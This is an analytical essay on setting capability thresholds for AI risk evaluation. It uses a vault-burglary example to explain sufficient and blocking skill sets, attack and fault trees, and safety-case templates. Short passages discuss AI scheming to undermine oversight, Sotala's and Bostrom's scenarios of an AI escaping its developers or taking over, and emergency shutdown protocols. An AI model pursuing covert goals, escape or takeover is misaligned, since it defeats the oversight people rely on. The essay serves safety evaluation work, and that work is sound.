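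Deleting the larger sets matters because analysts often learn about routes from past cases, in which people often did more than they needed to. An analyst who knew only about the gang would think that a burglar had to be able to both pick locks and drill, and would set the threshold too high. But it helps to check why the gang did both, because if the vault had two doors and only one could be picked, the shorter set of planning and lock-picking was never enough.

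Five skills can be present or absent in 32 combinations, of which 17 are enough to burgle this vault. The three minimal sets describe all 17, since a combination is enough exactly when it contains one of them. This works only if gaining a skill never makes a burglar less able. Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues (2023), in *ATM*, make the same assumption, called coherence, about attack trees, which are diagrams security analysts use to break an attacker's goal into steps joined by "and" and "or". A minimal attack is a set of steps that succeeds but would fail if any one step were removed. In their example, an attacker can gain administrator access to a satellite's ground-station database through two minimal attacks, which share two steps and differ in the third.

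The assumption is more likely to hold for skills than for steps. An extra step can ruin a burglary, for example if one burglar starts drilling while another is charming the guard. An extra skill is less likely to cause such problems, because a burglar who knows how to drill can choose not to.

### Necessary skills and blocking sets

A skill is necessary if it appears in every minimal sufficient set. If the analyst knows only the two ways of breaking in, planning appears in both and looks necessary. Once the analyst adds a third set, made up of persuasion and forgery, no skill appears in all three, so no skill is necessary. Discovering a new route can shorten the list of necessary skills but never add to it, provided the earlier routes were right. The analyst therefore has to have found every route to establish that a skill is necessary.

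Drilling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the burglary, but it still matters. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie called this kind of condition an INUS condition. Drilling is *insufficient* alone but a *necessary* part of the set "planning and drilling", which is *unnecessary* but *sufficient*. In Mackie's example, a short circuit starts a house fire. The short circuit needed flammable material nearby, and something else could have started a fire instead, but we still say that the short circuit caused this one. Most skills on a realistic list for a hazardous task are probably INUS conditions.

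To show that a burglar cannot get in, the analyst has to find something missing from every sufficient set. A burglar who cannot plan cannot break in at all. One who can plan must lack both lock-picking and drilling to be unable to break in. Lacking either persuasion or forgery closes the remaining route. Combining these possibilities gives four blocking sets:

- planning and persuasion
- planning and forgery
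- lock-picking, drilling and persuasion
- lock-picking, drilling and forgery

To burgle the vault by a known route, a burglar needs at least one skill from each blocking set. That is also enough, because anyone with a skill from each blocking set has every skill in at least one sufficient set.

Testers can show ability by finding every skill in one sufficient set, but to show inability they need to establish that every skill in one blocking set is absent. For the vault, two tests can be enough to show either. If a task instead has ten routes that each require three skills, and no two routes share a skill, three passes would show ability, while showing inability would take at least ten failures, one for each route.

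Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a pass as conclusive evidence that the system has the tested ability, which sets a lower bound on what it can do. Failing does not set an upper bound, because the system might have done better with a different approach. Passing tests of the separate skills does not quite prove that a system can do the whole task, since it must also be able to combine them.

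*Safety case template for frontier AI* makes inability much easier to show. It uses two groups of tests, one for discovering software vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them, and counts them as adequate if failure in *either* group implies that the threat is of no concern. Each group is then a blocking set with one member, so the argument depends on both skills being necessary. If they are, a convincing failure in one group is enough to show inability. But an attacker could exploit a vulnerability that someone else had discovered, and unless the threat model excludes this, failure at discovery shows very little. The template calls for experiments and expert opinion to support the choice of tests, and the most important question for the experts is whether an attacker could skip discovery in this way.

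Reliability engineers have long calculated sets like these, but their terms are easy to misread because the names swap depending on which outcome is treated as the unwanted event. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and traces it back to basic events, such as the failure of a pump. Vatn (2011), in *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems*, defines a cut set as a set of basic events that together ensure the unwanted event. A path set is a set of basic events whose joint absence prevents it. If the unwanted event is the burglary and the basic events are the burglar's having each skill, the minimal cut sets are the three sufficient sets. If the unwanted event is instead the burglary's failure and the basic events are the burglar's lacking each skill, the same three sets are the minimal path sets, and the four blocking sets are the minimal cut sets.

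| This report | Attack tree | Fault tree for the harmful event | Reliability diagram of the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sufficient set | Minimal attack | Minimal cut set | Minimal path set |
| Blocking set, with nothing superfluous | Set of steps whose absence stops every attack | Minimal path set | Minimal cut set |

In a fault tree for a harmful event, a cut set is a set of skills that together are enough to cause the event. The name can suggest the opposite, a set that stops the attacker. A developer who confused the two meanings would take evidence that a model can do the task as evidence that it cannot.

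### Precursory capabilities and "but for" skills

Pistillo and Stix, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used the vault to explain precursory capabilities. They define these "but for" skills as "simpler skills without which a certain action is impossible". They would arrange the skills along a gradient of zones that ends at a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. Developers would report each precursory capability to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) goes further and proposes that standards bodies draw up a shared list of these capabilities for developers to adopt in their safety policies.

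In their version of the vault, the thief needs locksmithing, which requires proficiency with tools, precision, hand-eye coordination and technical knowledge of locks. The thief also needs even more basic abilities: to see or feel the vault and to hold the tools.

A burglar can get into a vault by drilling or by persuading the staff to let them in, so locksmithing is not a "but for" skill for burgling one. The attack tree in Schneier on Security's *Attack Trees* gives four ways to open a safe: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Only the first clearly needs a locksmith. Pistillo and Stix also say that a thief with locksmithing abilities is "more effective" than one without them. That is probably true, but it doesn't make locksmithing necessary.

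Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make the objection about AI systems generally in *Declare and Justify*. If supposed precursors are not prerequisites, developers may create a dangerous model without noticing, because the precursors they were watching for never appeared. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can yet rigorously justify assuming that precursors are necessary, because researchers do not understand well enough how models acquire abilities. Even a real prerequisite may give no warning, because some third factor could produce both it and the dangerous ability at the same time.

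Precursory capabilities can be defended, since lock-picking is a "but for" skill within the lock-picking route. Pistillo and Stix also suggest in a footnote that the skills should form a network showing their causal connections. If that network included "or" as well as "and", it would be much the same as the tree above.

Some precursors also seem necessary for conceptual reasons. The main example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A system cannot reason about the need to undermine other people's oversight if it cannot reason about how others can affect it. It is hard to see how an unlisted route could avoid that requirement. Barnett and Thiergart similarly accept that a model will probably be able to do basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

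The best defence, I think it is fair to say on Apollo's behalf, is that a warning sign does not have to be necessary.

Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) presents these capabilities mainly as a source of early warning, which would give developers and governments more time to respond. If most systems that can burgle a vault learn to pick locks first, an alarm for lock-picking is useful even though it misses the occasional system that drills instead. But the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that a system can't burgle a vault.

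This defence works for warnings but not for claims of inability, and skills that are useful for one tend to be poor evidence for the other. Skills that every route requires are often so basic that any capable system has them, so finding them in a model is weak evidence of danger, although their absence would be decisive. Specialised skills such as lock-picking are more alarming when they appear, but other routes may not require them. A developer can reasonably use a list of precursors to decide when to look more closely, but needs a blocking set to argue that a model is safe because it lacks certain skills.

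### Adding levels

Skills come in degrees, so each route needs a requirement profile that lists the minimum level for each skill. Suppose testers grade each skill from 0 to 5, and the three routes require and the two systems reach the levels below.

| | Planning | Lock-picking | Drilling | Persuasion | Forgery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-picking route | 2 | 4 | – | – | – | – |
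| Drilling route | 3 | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Persuasion route | – | – | – | 4 | 3 | – |
| System A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.6 |
| System B | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

System A is better overall but cannot burgle the vault by any route, because it is one level short in lock-picking, drilling and persuasion. System B is useless at three of the five skills but has exactly what the drilling route requires. A threshold based on the average would have to be 1.0 or lower to flag B, and it would then flag A as well.

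Giving some skills more weight does not solve the problem. System C, with persuasion 4, forgery 3 and no other skills, can also burgle the vault. B leads A by one level in drilling but trails by three in persuasion, so B scores higher than A only if drilling has more than three times the weight of persuasion. C leads A by one level in persuasion but trails by one in drilling, so C scores higher than A only if persuasion has more weight than drilling. These two conditions cannot both hold if weights are zero or more, so no such weighted average can separate the two dangerous systems from the harmless one.

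The rule that does separate them compares levels within each route. Let *a<sub>s</sub>* be the system's level in skill *s*, and let *r<sub>s</sub>* be the level that route *r* requires. The system's margin in that skill is *a<sub>s</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*. A route is only as feasible as its weakest skill, so the analyst takes the lowest margin within each route. The system needs only one route, so the analyst then takes the highest of these results:

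*M* = max<sub>*r*</sub> min<sub>*s* in *r*</sub> (*a<sub>s</sub>* − *r<sub>s</sub>*)

The system can do the task if *M* is zero or more. For A, the lowest margin is −1 on every route, so *M* = −1. For B, the lowest margins are −4 for lock-picking, 0 for drilling and −4 for persuasion, so *M* = 0.

The size of *M* depends on how the scales compare with each other, but whether it is negative does not. One level of drilling may take a weekend to learn, while one level of persuasion may take years, so a score of −1 doesn't measure how close A is to the threshold. It is more useful to know that an improvement of one level in any of three skills would make A dangerous, and that a developer who monitored only lock-picking could miss an improvement in the other two.

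Attack-tree analysts use a similar calculation called "min skill". Nicoletti and colleagues give a version, which also appears in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025), that assigns each step a difficulty. An attack is as difficult as its hardest step, and the goal is as difficult as its easiest attack. For the vault, the hardest requirements on the three routes are 4, 3 and 4, so the result is 3, the lowest level at which a burglar equally good at everything can get in. Because the calculation puts all skills on one scale, it suits attackers whose skills are about equal but can mislead when they are uneven. System A fails despite having level 3 in four of the five skills, while System B succeeds with only level 2 in drilling.

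*A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (2025) explains that an analyst calculates the cost of the cheapest attack by adding the costs of steps joined by "and" and picking the cheapest of those joined by "or". Skills do not add up in this way because they can be reused. A burglar who needs two forged documents has to pay for both, but needs only enough skill to forge the harder one.

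Levels also complicate the blocking sets. There are now three ways to be unable to break in:

- planning below 2
- planning below 3 and lock-picking below 4
- lock-picking below 4 and drilling below 2

Each must be combined with either persuasion below 4 or forgery below 3, which makes six blocking conditions instead of four. The two extra conditions arise because a system with mediocre planning skill (level 2) can still use the lock-picking route but not the drilling route. A test that records only whether a system "can plan" would not detect this difference.

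The profiles apply only to a vault with particular defences. If the bank hired a second guard, the drilling route might require planning 4, and B would no longer get in. In *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025) include defences in the tree, so an analyst can switch them on or off and recalculate the smallest combinations of attacks and accidental failures that cause harm. One of their queries about a satellite service checks whether an attacker could disrupt flight operations without compromising the software supply chain, assuming that certain scanning tools are inactive. This tests whether the compromise is necessary under stated defences, and any claim that a step is necessary should likewise state the defences it assumes.

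*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The same is true of *M*.

### Partners

Suppose system A works with a human partner who has drilling 2 and none of the other skills. The partner cannot burgle the vault alone because they cannot plan, and A cannot do it alone either. Together they have planning 3 and drilling 2, exactly what the drilling route requires. If the threat model concerns a person helped by an AI system, the analyst should therefore calculate *M* for the pair.

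This calculation assumes that a pair's level in each skill is the higher of the two partners' levels. The same assumption appears in knowledge space theory, which Jean-Paul Doignon and Jean-Claude Falmagne developed to assess what students know. *The Language of Pre-Topology in Knowledge Spaces* (Lin, Cao and Li, 2021) defines one of the theory's structures, the skill multimap, which assigns to each problem one or more sets of skills, called competencies. A student can solve a problem if they have every skill in at least one of its competencies. When no competency for a problem contains another, the skill multimap is called a skill function. The three minimal sufficient sets for the vault form a skill function with a single problem.

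In *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) add levels of proficiency, from 0 to 1, and combine people's skills by taking the higher level for each skill. They prove that if every competency includes a single skill that would be enough alone, people working together can solve only the problems that at least one of them could already solve. No single skill is enough for the vault, so partners can succeed together where neither could alone. The same is true of any hazardous task that requires several skills at once, so testing the model and the user separately will miss what they can do together.

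Taking the higher level for each skill can overestimate what a pair can do. A planner has to explain the plan to the driller, who has to understand it and report problems. If they communicate badly, the pair may be less capable than its combined profile suggests. Taking the higher level can also underestimate a pair, since two lock-pickers at level 3 might manage a level 4 lock by correcting each other's mistakes. Combining levels is also difficult when an AI system knows how to drill but has no hands, and the person working with it has steady hands but doesn't know where to drill. Neither has "drilling" as a single skill, although together they do. The analyst can deal with this by splitting drilling into knowledge and manual technique.

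If the actor is fixed in advance, the analyst can subtract the actor's skills from each set to find what the system must contribute. For an actor who can drill, "planning and drilling" becomes "planning". IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with only one member, like this one, a single point of failure. If the analyst ignored skill levels, they would also delete "planning and lock-picking", because it contains "planning", and lock-picking would disappear from the analysis.

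When skills have levels, deleting the lock-picking route would be a mistake. The actor does the drilling, so the drilling route requires only planning at level 3 from the system. The lock-picking route requires planning at level 2 and lock-picking at level 4. A system at those levels meets the lock-picking profile but not the drilling profile. An analyst should delete a profile only if another profile requires no more of any skill, so the lock-picking profile has to stay on the list.

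### When one skill can make up for another

Extra ability in one skill can sometimes make up for a shortfall in another, although it has not in the example so far. Suppose that careful planning gives the burglar more time at the door, and each extra level of planning makes up for one missing level of lock-picking. The lock-picking route then requires a total of 6 across the two skills, instead of 2 in one and 4 in the other. System A has 3 in each, so it can now burgle the vault even though its abilities have not changed.

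The analyst can still use the same rule by listing more profiles. If levels run from 0 to 5 and a task requires planning and lock-picking levels that total 6, the five profiles are (1, 5), (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) and (5, 1). Cao and colleagues give a small example of this kind, in which a student can solve a problem with level 0.2 in one skill, or with level 0.1 in that skill and 0.3 in another. As long as the scales have a limited number of levels and more skill never hurts, a finite list of minimal profiles can represent any pattern of compensation.

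Analysts need to find out whether skills compensate for one another, and by how much. An analyst who overlooks compensation will set the threshold too high, as with A, while assuming too much of it makes the threshold too low and, at the extreme, amounts to using averages. Compensation may also partly explain why Zhou and colleagues got better predictions from a trained statistical model than from comparing demands and abilities directly. A reasonable approach is to ask experts about particular trade-offs, such as whether a mediocre lock-picker with unlimited time could open this lock, and to add a profile whenever they say yes.

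### How the number of sets grows

The vault has three minimal sets, but larger tasks can have far more. A task with *n* skills has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible combinations of skills, and at most as many minimal sets as there are ways to choose half of the skills (rounding down if *n* is odd). That maximum is 10 for five skills, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty. Real tasks should rarely come close to it, because it is reached when any half of the skills is enough.

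The number of minimal sets depends more on the structure of the task than on the number of skills. A task can have few minimal sufficient sets and many minimal blocking sets, or the reverse. If a task has seven stages and three alternative skills for each stage, there are 3<sup>7</sup>, or 2,187, minimal sufficient sets but only seven minimal blocking sets, each consisting of the three alternatives for one stage. The task with ten separate routes of three skills has only ten minimal sufficient sets but 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, minimal blocking sets.

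Computers can handle many of these cases without listing every combination. Nicoletti and colleagues use binary decision diagrams, which check one item at a time and merge branches that lead to the same remaining questions. For the vault, the first question might be whether the burglar can plan. If so, the next is whether they can pick locks and then, if necessary, whether they can drill. A burglar who cannot plan, or who can plan but neither pick nor drill, might still talk their way in, so both branches lead to the same questions about persuasion and forgery. Five questions cover all 32 combinations. In the worst case the size of such a diagram grows exponentially, but Nicoletti and colleagues describe the method as quite fast in practice.

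Classifying a single system is even easier, because the analyst can work up the tree, taking the lowest margin at each "and" and the highest at each "or". If different routes require different levels of the same skill, the tree needs a separate entry for each level, such as planning 2 for lock-picking and planning 3 for drilling. A developer with 2,187 sufficient sets could therefore publish the tree and its levels as the threshold, and anyone with a system's test results could check whether the system reaches it.

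## Looking for routes that were missed

The calculations for the vault assumed that its three routes were the only ones. On a real task, nobody can be sure that every route has been found. A missing route can make the threshold too high, but never too low.

### Which way each mistake moves the threshold

A system can do the task if it meets all the skill levels for at least one route. Leaving a route off the list can therefore only shrink the set of systems the analyst flags as capable, or leave it unchanged. If the listed routes are right, every flagged system is capable, and the only possible mistake is to clear a capable system.

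Likewise, leaving out a route can lower the score *M* but never raise it, because *M* is the highest result over all the routes. System C has persuasion 4, forgery 3 and nothing else. An analyst who knew only the two ways of breaking in would give it a score of −3. Adding the route through persuasion and forgery raises the score to 0, although C has not changed.

Some missed routes don't affect the threshold. For example, adding a route that requires planning 4 and drilling 3 would not change it, because the listed drilling route already requires less of both skills.

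Mistakes within a route can go either way:

| Mistake | What happens | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The list leaves out a real route | Systems that can use only that route pass as safe | Too high |
| A route includes a skill it does not need, or sets a level too high | Capable systems that fall short in that skill pass as safe | Too high |
| A route leaves out a skill it needs, or sets a level too low | Systems that could not finish the task count as dangerous | Too low |
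| The list includes a route that nobody could complete | Systems that could not finish the task count as dangerous | Too low |

The first two mistakes are closely related. If the drilling route needs no planning, then drilling alone is a route the analyst missed. An easy way to look for missing routes is therefore to cross out each skill on a known route in turn and ask whether, and how, anyone could still finish the job without it.

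*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, similarly argues that if analysts model only some of the scenarios, their estimate of total risk may be systematically too low, so many current methods may give little more than a lower bound. A lower bound is useful for comparing safeguards, but it is a poor basis for a threshold, which has to allow for the worst case. The workshop also found no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where catalogues of attacks are relatively good.

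### How routes go missing

Most lists of requirements are based on how people do the task, and people choose methods that suit them. Suppose the vault has a keypad with a four-digit code. A burglar probably won't try all 10,000 codes by hand, so this method may never appear in records of past burglaries. A device that enters one code every five seconds could try them all within 14 hours, which would make lock-picking unnecessary unless the keypad shuts down after a few wrong codes.

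Testing can also miss routes. Evaluators sometimes train a model on examples of people completing a task, to make sure they see its best performance. *Safety case template for frontier AI* notes that a model may fail to learn from those examples but still succeed with a strategy the evaluators didn't think of.

Money can also replace a skill. A burglar who cannot forge papers may be able to buy them, and one who cannot pick locks may be able to hire a locksmith. The analyst should treat hiring as a new route with its own requirement profile, not just cross out lock-picking whenever the actor has money. The burglar has to find a willing locksmith, judge whether he is any good, and keep him quiet afterwards. For some systems, this will be the harder route.

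Many low-effort attempts can make up for low skill. Suppose a caller's story convinces the staff of one bank in a hundred. A caller who tries 300 banks then has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one, provided that the attempts are independent and the banks do not warn each other. An analyst who set the required skill level by asking what it takes to persuade a particular bank would set it much too high.

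The calls to 300 banks also take advantage of a specification that leaves the choice of vault open, since a thief who wants money does not care which vault it comes from. If the harm is the loss of the money, the thief could instead rob the van that delivers it. Analysts who describe the task by its best-known target will tend to miss easier targets where the harm would be just as great.

An actor's position can also substitute for a skill. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, points out that someone with ordinary human intelligence could start a world war if they controlled a nuclear power's arsenal. He also questions whether an AI system would have to escape from its developers to take over the world, which seems necessary only because stories that begin with an escape have had most of the attention. The developers might release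 the system deliberately, because of competition, crime, moral conviction, desperation or misplaced confidence in its safety. Or it might stay confined while the people around it come to follow all its advice.

### Skills that bring other skills

Sotala calls such arguments disjunctive, meaning that A or B or C could happen and any one of them would be bad enough. Much of the literature focuses on whether a system could become superintelligent, because a superintelligence would by assumption have whatever abilities a takeover requires. Sotala applies the disjunctive idea to abilities by considering a system that has only those "crucial capabilities". He names social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, says others no doubt exist, and expects many combinations to be equally dangerous, including some nobody has thought of. The level required in each capability depends on the world's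 defences. In the published chapter, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he adds that these capabilities could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

A system may also use the skills it has to acquire the ones it lacks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an extreme case in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He lists six broad abilities he calls "superpowers", including hacking, manipulating people and improving AI systems, and imagines a system that starts with the ability to improve AI systems and uses it to develop the other five. If that is possible, which is a large assumption, one skill is enough for almost any task, and separate requirement profiles are of little use. But a system that acquires skills in much more modest ways may also need to be reclassified.

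System A from the last section was one level short on every route. It has planning 3 and persuasion 3, but only drilling 1, and the drilling route requires 2. Suppose that persuasion 3 is enough to talk a lender into a loan, and that anyone with a loan and planning 3 can hire a competent driller. A could then get into the vault by borrowing money and hiring a driller. These two facts wouldn't appear in a tree for burgling a vault, because they aren't about vaults.

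An analyst can allow for this by writing such facts as rules ("persuasion 3 gives money", "money and planning 3 give drilling 2"), applying them to a system's profile until they add nothing new, and then comparing the enlarged profile with the routes. The rules need a time limit because a system that can plan and earn money could acquire nearly anything in unlimited time. A weekend, for example, might be enough to arrange the loan but not to find the driller. The limit should come from the task specification.

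Enlarging the profile gives general skills, such as learning from manuals or recruiting people, more weight than their place in the tree suggests, because they can fill gaps on most routes even if no route requires them.

### Ways of searching

The search for missed routes can start with records of past incidents, since somebody actually completed those routes. But participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* worried about biased reporting, and found that records often show that an incident happened but not which tools or abilities the attacker used. Databases of software vulnerabilities usually omit any contribution by AI. Governments keep some methods of attack secret, so *Safety case template for frontier AI* suggests that developers work with national authorities. Cybersecurity has MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, but no equivalent exists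 for biological or chemical weapons. Even complete records would mostly contain routes that suited people working without AI.

Experts can suggest routes that nobody has yet tried. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend including challengers from outside the company whose explicit job is to find flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Touzet and colleagues describe the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasoning and then revise their answers. This works well for estimating a number, but an analyst compiling a list of routes should keep the first-round answers, because the search is meant to find odd suggestions that only one expert makes, and a process designed to produce agreement may remove them.

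Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models as the experts in a Delphi process, which made the process easier to reproduce. A model could produce a long list of routes in minutes. But several copies of one model were trained on the same documents, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between a locksmith and a fraud investigator.

A more systematic method is to work backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, asking at each step what else could have produced the result. Touzet and colleagues pair this with event trees, which run forwards from an initiating event. In the vault example, working backwards from the missing money leads to the delivery van, which could be easy to overlook when starting from a list of burglars' skills. Working forwards from a system's ability to imitate a voice leads to the telephone as a possible route. *Open Problems in AI Risk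 Modeling* describes a framework that traces pathways in both directions and covers a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting category by category, instead of starting from a few familiar scenarios.

People still have to imagine the answers, and a tidy tree can make those answers look more complete than they are. Touzet and colleagues discuss this problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The writer of a safety case looks for the minimum evidence that would support the claim, not for every path to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that a compelling argument can hide failures nobody examined and wanted analysts to try to show that the system is *unsafe*.

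Finally, evaluators can give a capable model a goal in a safe environment and let it choose the method. They can do this in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. If the model succeeds in an unexpected way, the evaluators have found a route that works at least in the simulation. Failure is much less informative, because the simulation may omit a route or the model may lack the skills the route requires. For example, a model can't talk its way into a simulated bank by phone if the simulation has no telephones. A more skilled successor could also use a route that the current model failed to find.

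### Estimating how many routes are left

If two teams search separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many routes both have missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one team lists 12 routes and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 routes, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the routes that exist, then its 10 routes are two-thirds of the total, and the total is 15. In general, the estimate is the product of the two list lengths divided by the overlap:

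*N* ≈ (12 × 10) / 8 = 15

Together the teams know 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different routes, so about one is still missing.

The estimate assumes that the second team was as likely to find a route the first team had missed as one the first team had found. This assumption is its weak point, because experts with the same training tend to think of the same things. Suppose that 30 routes exist, of which 15 are fairly obvious and 15 are so obscure that neither team would think of them. The first team finds 80% of the obvious routes and the second finds two-thirds of them, independently. They can expect to list 12 and 10 routes with 8 in common, as before. The estimate is again 15, which is the right number of obvious routes, but the teams have missed 16 routes instead of one.

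High overlap is therefore only weak evidence that few routes were missed, because the teams may simply think alike. Low overlap is a much clearer sign of missed routes. If the same lists had only 3 routes in common, the estimated total would be 40, of which the teams would have found 19. The analyst should still check that the teams didn't describe the same routes in different words or pad their lists with impossible ones, since both would reduce the overlap and inflate the estimate.

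Small lists also make the estimate unstable. An overlap of 6 instead of 8 would raise the estimated total from 15 to 20, and the number still missing from one to four. The estimate also doesn't measure how difficult the missing routes are. Even if the teams have found 14 of 15 routes, the one they missed might be the easiest, and the threshold depends on the routes that require the least. Choosing teams with different backgrounds and keeping them apart until both have finished would help.

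### A safety case that allows for unknown attacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Arthur Goemans and colleagues, 2024) deals with missed routes more explicitly than most work of its kind. Its argument first divides cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble known attacks, and novel ones, which are all the rest, so every attack falls into one group or the other.

For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining an actor, a way of causing harm and a target. Actors range from novices with no technical background to well-resourced states, and targets range from soft ones to hardened national infrastructure. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the developer evaluates at least the "easiest" risk models, which require the least sophisticated capabilities. The reasoning is that a system unable to help even in these scenarios is unlikely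 to be of high concern in others. To support its choice, the developer can cite risk modelling by authoritative outsiders or have outsiders validate its own.

In the template's example of a technical non-expert, the system counts as giving uplift if it raises that person's performance to that of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier up. For each group of tests, the developer sets a score that separates the two tiers, and argues that the system scored below it even though the testers did their best to bring out its abilities.

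None of this would work for novel attacks, because nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has imagined. The template instead calls for three kinds of evidence:

- The developer monitors the system, its use by others and the wider threat landscape, so that it will notice a new kind of attack.
- A written protocol commits the developer to revising the safety case when monitoring turns up a new risk.
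- An emergency protocol describes how to take the system offline promptly if the case is failing.

This is a sensible response, but it changes the argument. In the conventional branch the developer argues that the system cannot do the harm, while in the novel branch the developer argues that if it can, somebody will notice in time. The template lists two ways this could fail: the harm may spread faster than anyone can respond, and a company has strong commercial reasons not to shut down its own product. If the developer has published the model's weights, taking its own copy offline accomplishes little.

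Barrett and colleagues filled in part of the novel branch with invented figures to see how much confidence it could support. They assume the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. They infer that an AI-enabled novel attack will not cause more than $1 billion of damage in the seven days after its detection, because no past novel attack did. They note that there might be delays between detecting the attack, revising the case and shutting the system down, that staff might not follow the emergency protocol under pressure, and that the argument counts only financial harm. The inference from past attacks to future ones seems even weaker, because people devised the past attacks and this branch exists for attacks that may resemble nothing seen before.

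The fragment has seven components, all of which must hold. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993<sup>7</sup> ≈ 0.95). With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the conclusion would be only about 70%. These figures assume that the components are independent, and several separate lines of support for one claim could improve them. Even so, 99.3% confidence is hard to justify for a claim about how a company will behave in an emergency.

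### From the easiest scenario to the harder ones

Starting with the easiest scenario saves a great deal of testing if failing it implies failing all the others. That holds only when the harder scenarios require at least as much of every skill. For example, a burglar who cannot pick a simple padlock will not pick the vault's lock. The drilling route counts as the easiest because an all-round burglar needs only level 3 to use it, whereas the persuasion route requires level 4. But System C can neither plan nor drill, so it fails the drilling route completely and still succeeds by persuasion.

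In the cyber case, the inference is fairly safe when the method stays the same and only the target is better defended. It is riskier when the method changes, because a system that is very bad at finding software flaws may be very good at writing deceptive messages.

Changing the actor can reverse the inference. A system's failure to help a non-expert provides no assurance about an expert, who may need only one thing from the system when the non-expert needs nearly everything. For example, a system with planning 3 and no other skills is useless to a complete novice, but a burglar who can already drill will get into the vault with its help.

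Some evidence supports the template's shortcut. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the capabilities of language models tend to improve together, so a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. If all skills improved together, the easiest scenario would be the first that a system could manage. But the correlation is far from perfect, as Gemini's uneven results on Google DeepMind's cyber challenges showed.

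A safer rule is to test the easiest scenario *of each kind*, meaning every requirement profile that remains after the analyst removes the redundant ones. For the vault, that means all three routes. For cyberattacks, it would probably mean one soft target for each method and each type of actor, which is more work than testing a single scenario but much less than testing the whole grid.

Developers can no longer use the inability argument for a system such as OpenAI's Astra, so the case for deploying it has to rest on safeguards. The argument is still useful for weaker systems, but the template leaves open whether a developer can ever know that it has identified all the relevant risk models. According to the template, this may be the core challenge for such cases.

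### Which routes should count

Missing a route is dangerous, but an analyst who includes every route that anyone can think of will conclude that every system is dangerous, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. Even a pocket calculator would count as able to burgle the vault, because its owner could use it to keep accounts, the accounts could help a business prosper, and the profits could pay for a gang. Each step is possible, but the calculator contributes only to the first.

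The analyst therefore needs to filter the routes, and most of the criteria are already in the task specification. A threshold concerns what a system adds to existing tools, which rules out the calculator, since the owner could have used another one or worked by hand. The specification also limits the actor's time, money and number of attempts. If the actor wants to make a profit this year, the analyst can exclude a route that takes thirty years or costs more than the vault contains.

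Each step on a route also needs some evidence that an actor of the specified kind could carry it out. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, trace possible pathways from AI to catastrophe and insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. For example, evidence that a system can write a convincing letter does not show that the bank would open its vault for whoever carries it. They are equally strict about safety claims, holding that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from that pathway, but that any conclusion about overall risk still requires examining the alternatives.

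A filter can remove a real route, and the threshold will then be too high, just as if nobody had thought of the route. The analyst should therefore record each rejected route and the reason for rejecting it. Routes rejected as "too expensive" should be checked with particular care, because making expensive steps cheaper is one of the main ways AI changes the threat. When a new model arrives, checking whether the old reasons still hold should be quicker than starting the search again.

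The filter can be looser when crossing the threshold leads only to further testing than when it leads to a long pause.

### Too many stages or too many routes

People who write about AI risk have argued for years over these two mistakes. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the first, using a name it takes from the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Someone lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a tiny number. The main example is Nate Silver's forecast in August 2015 that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one (0.5<sup>6</sup> ≈ 1.6%). By late March 2016, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put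 Trump's chance of the nomination at 75%.

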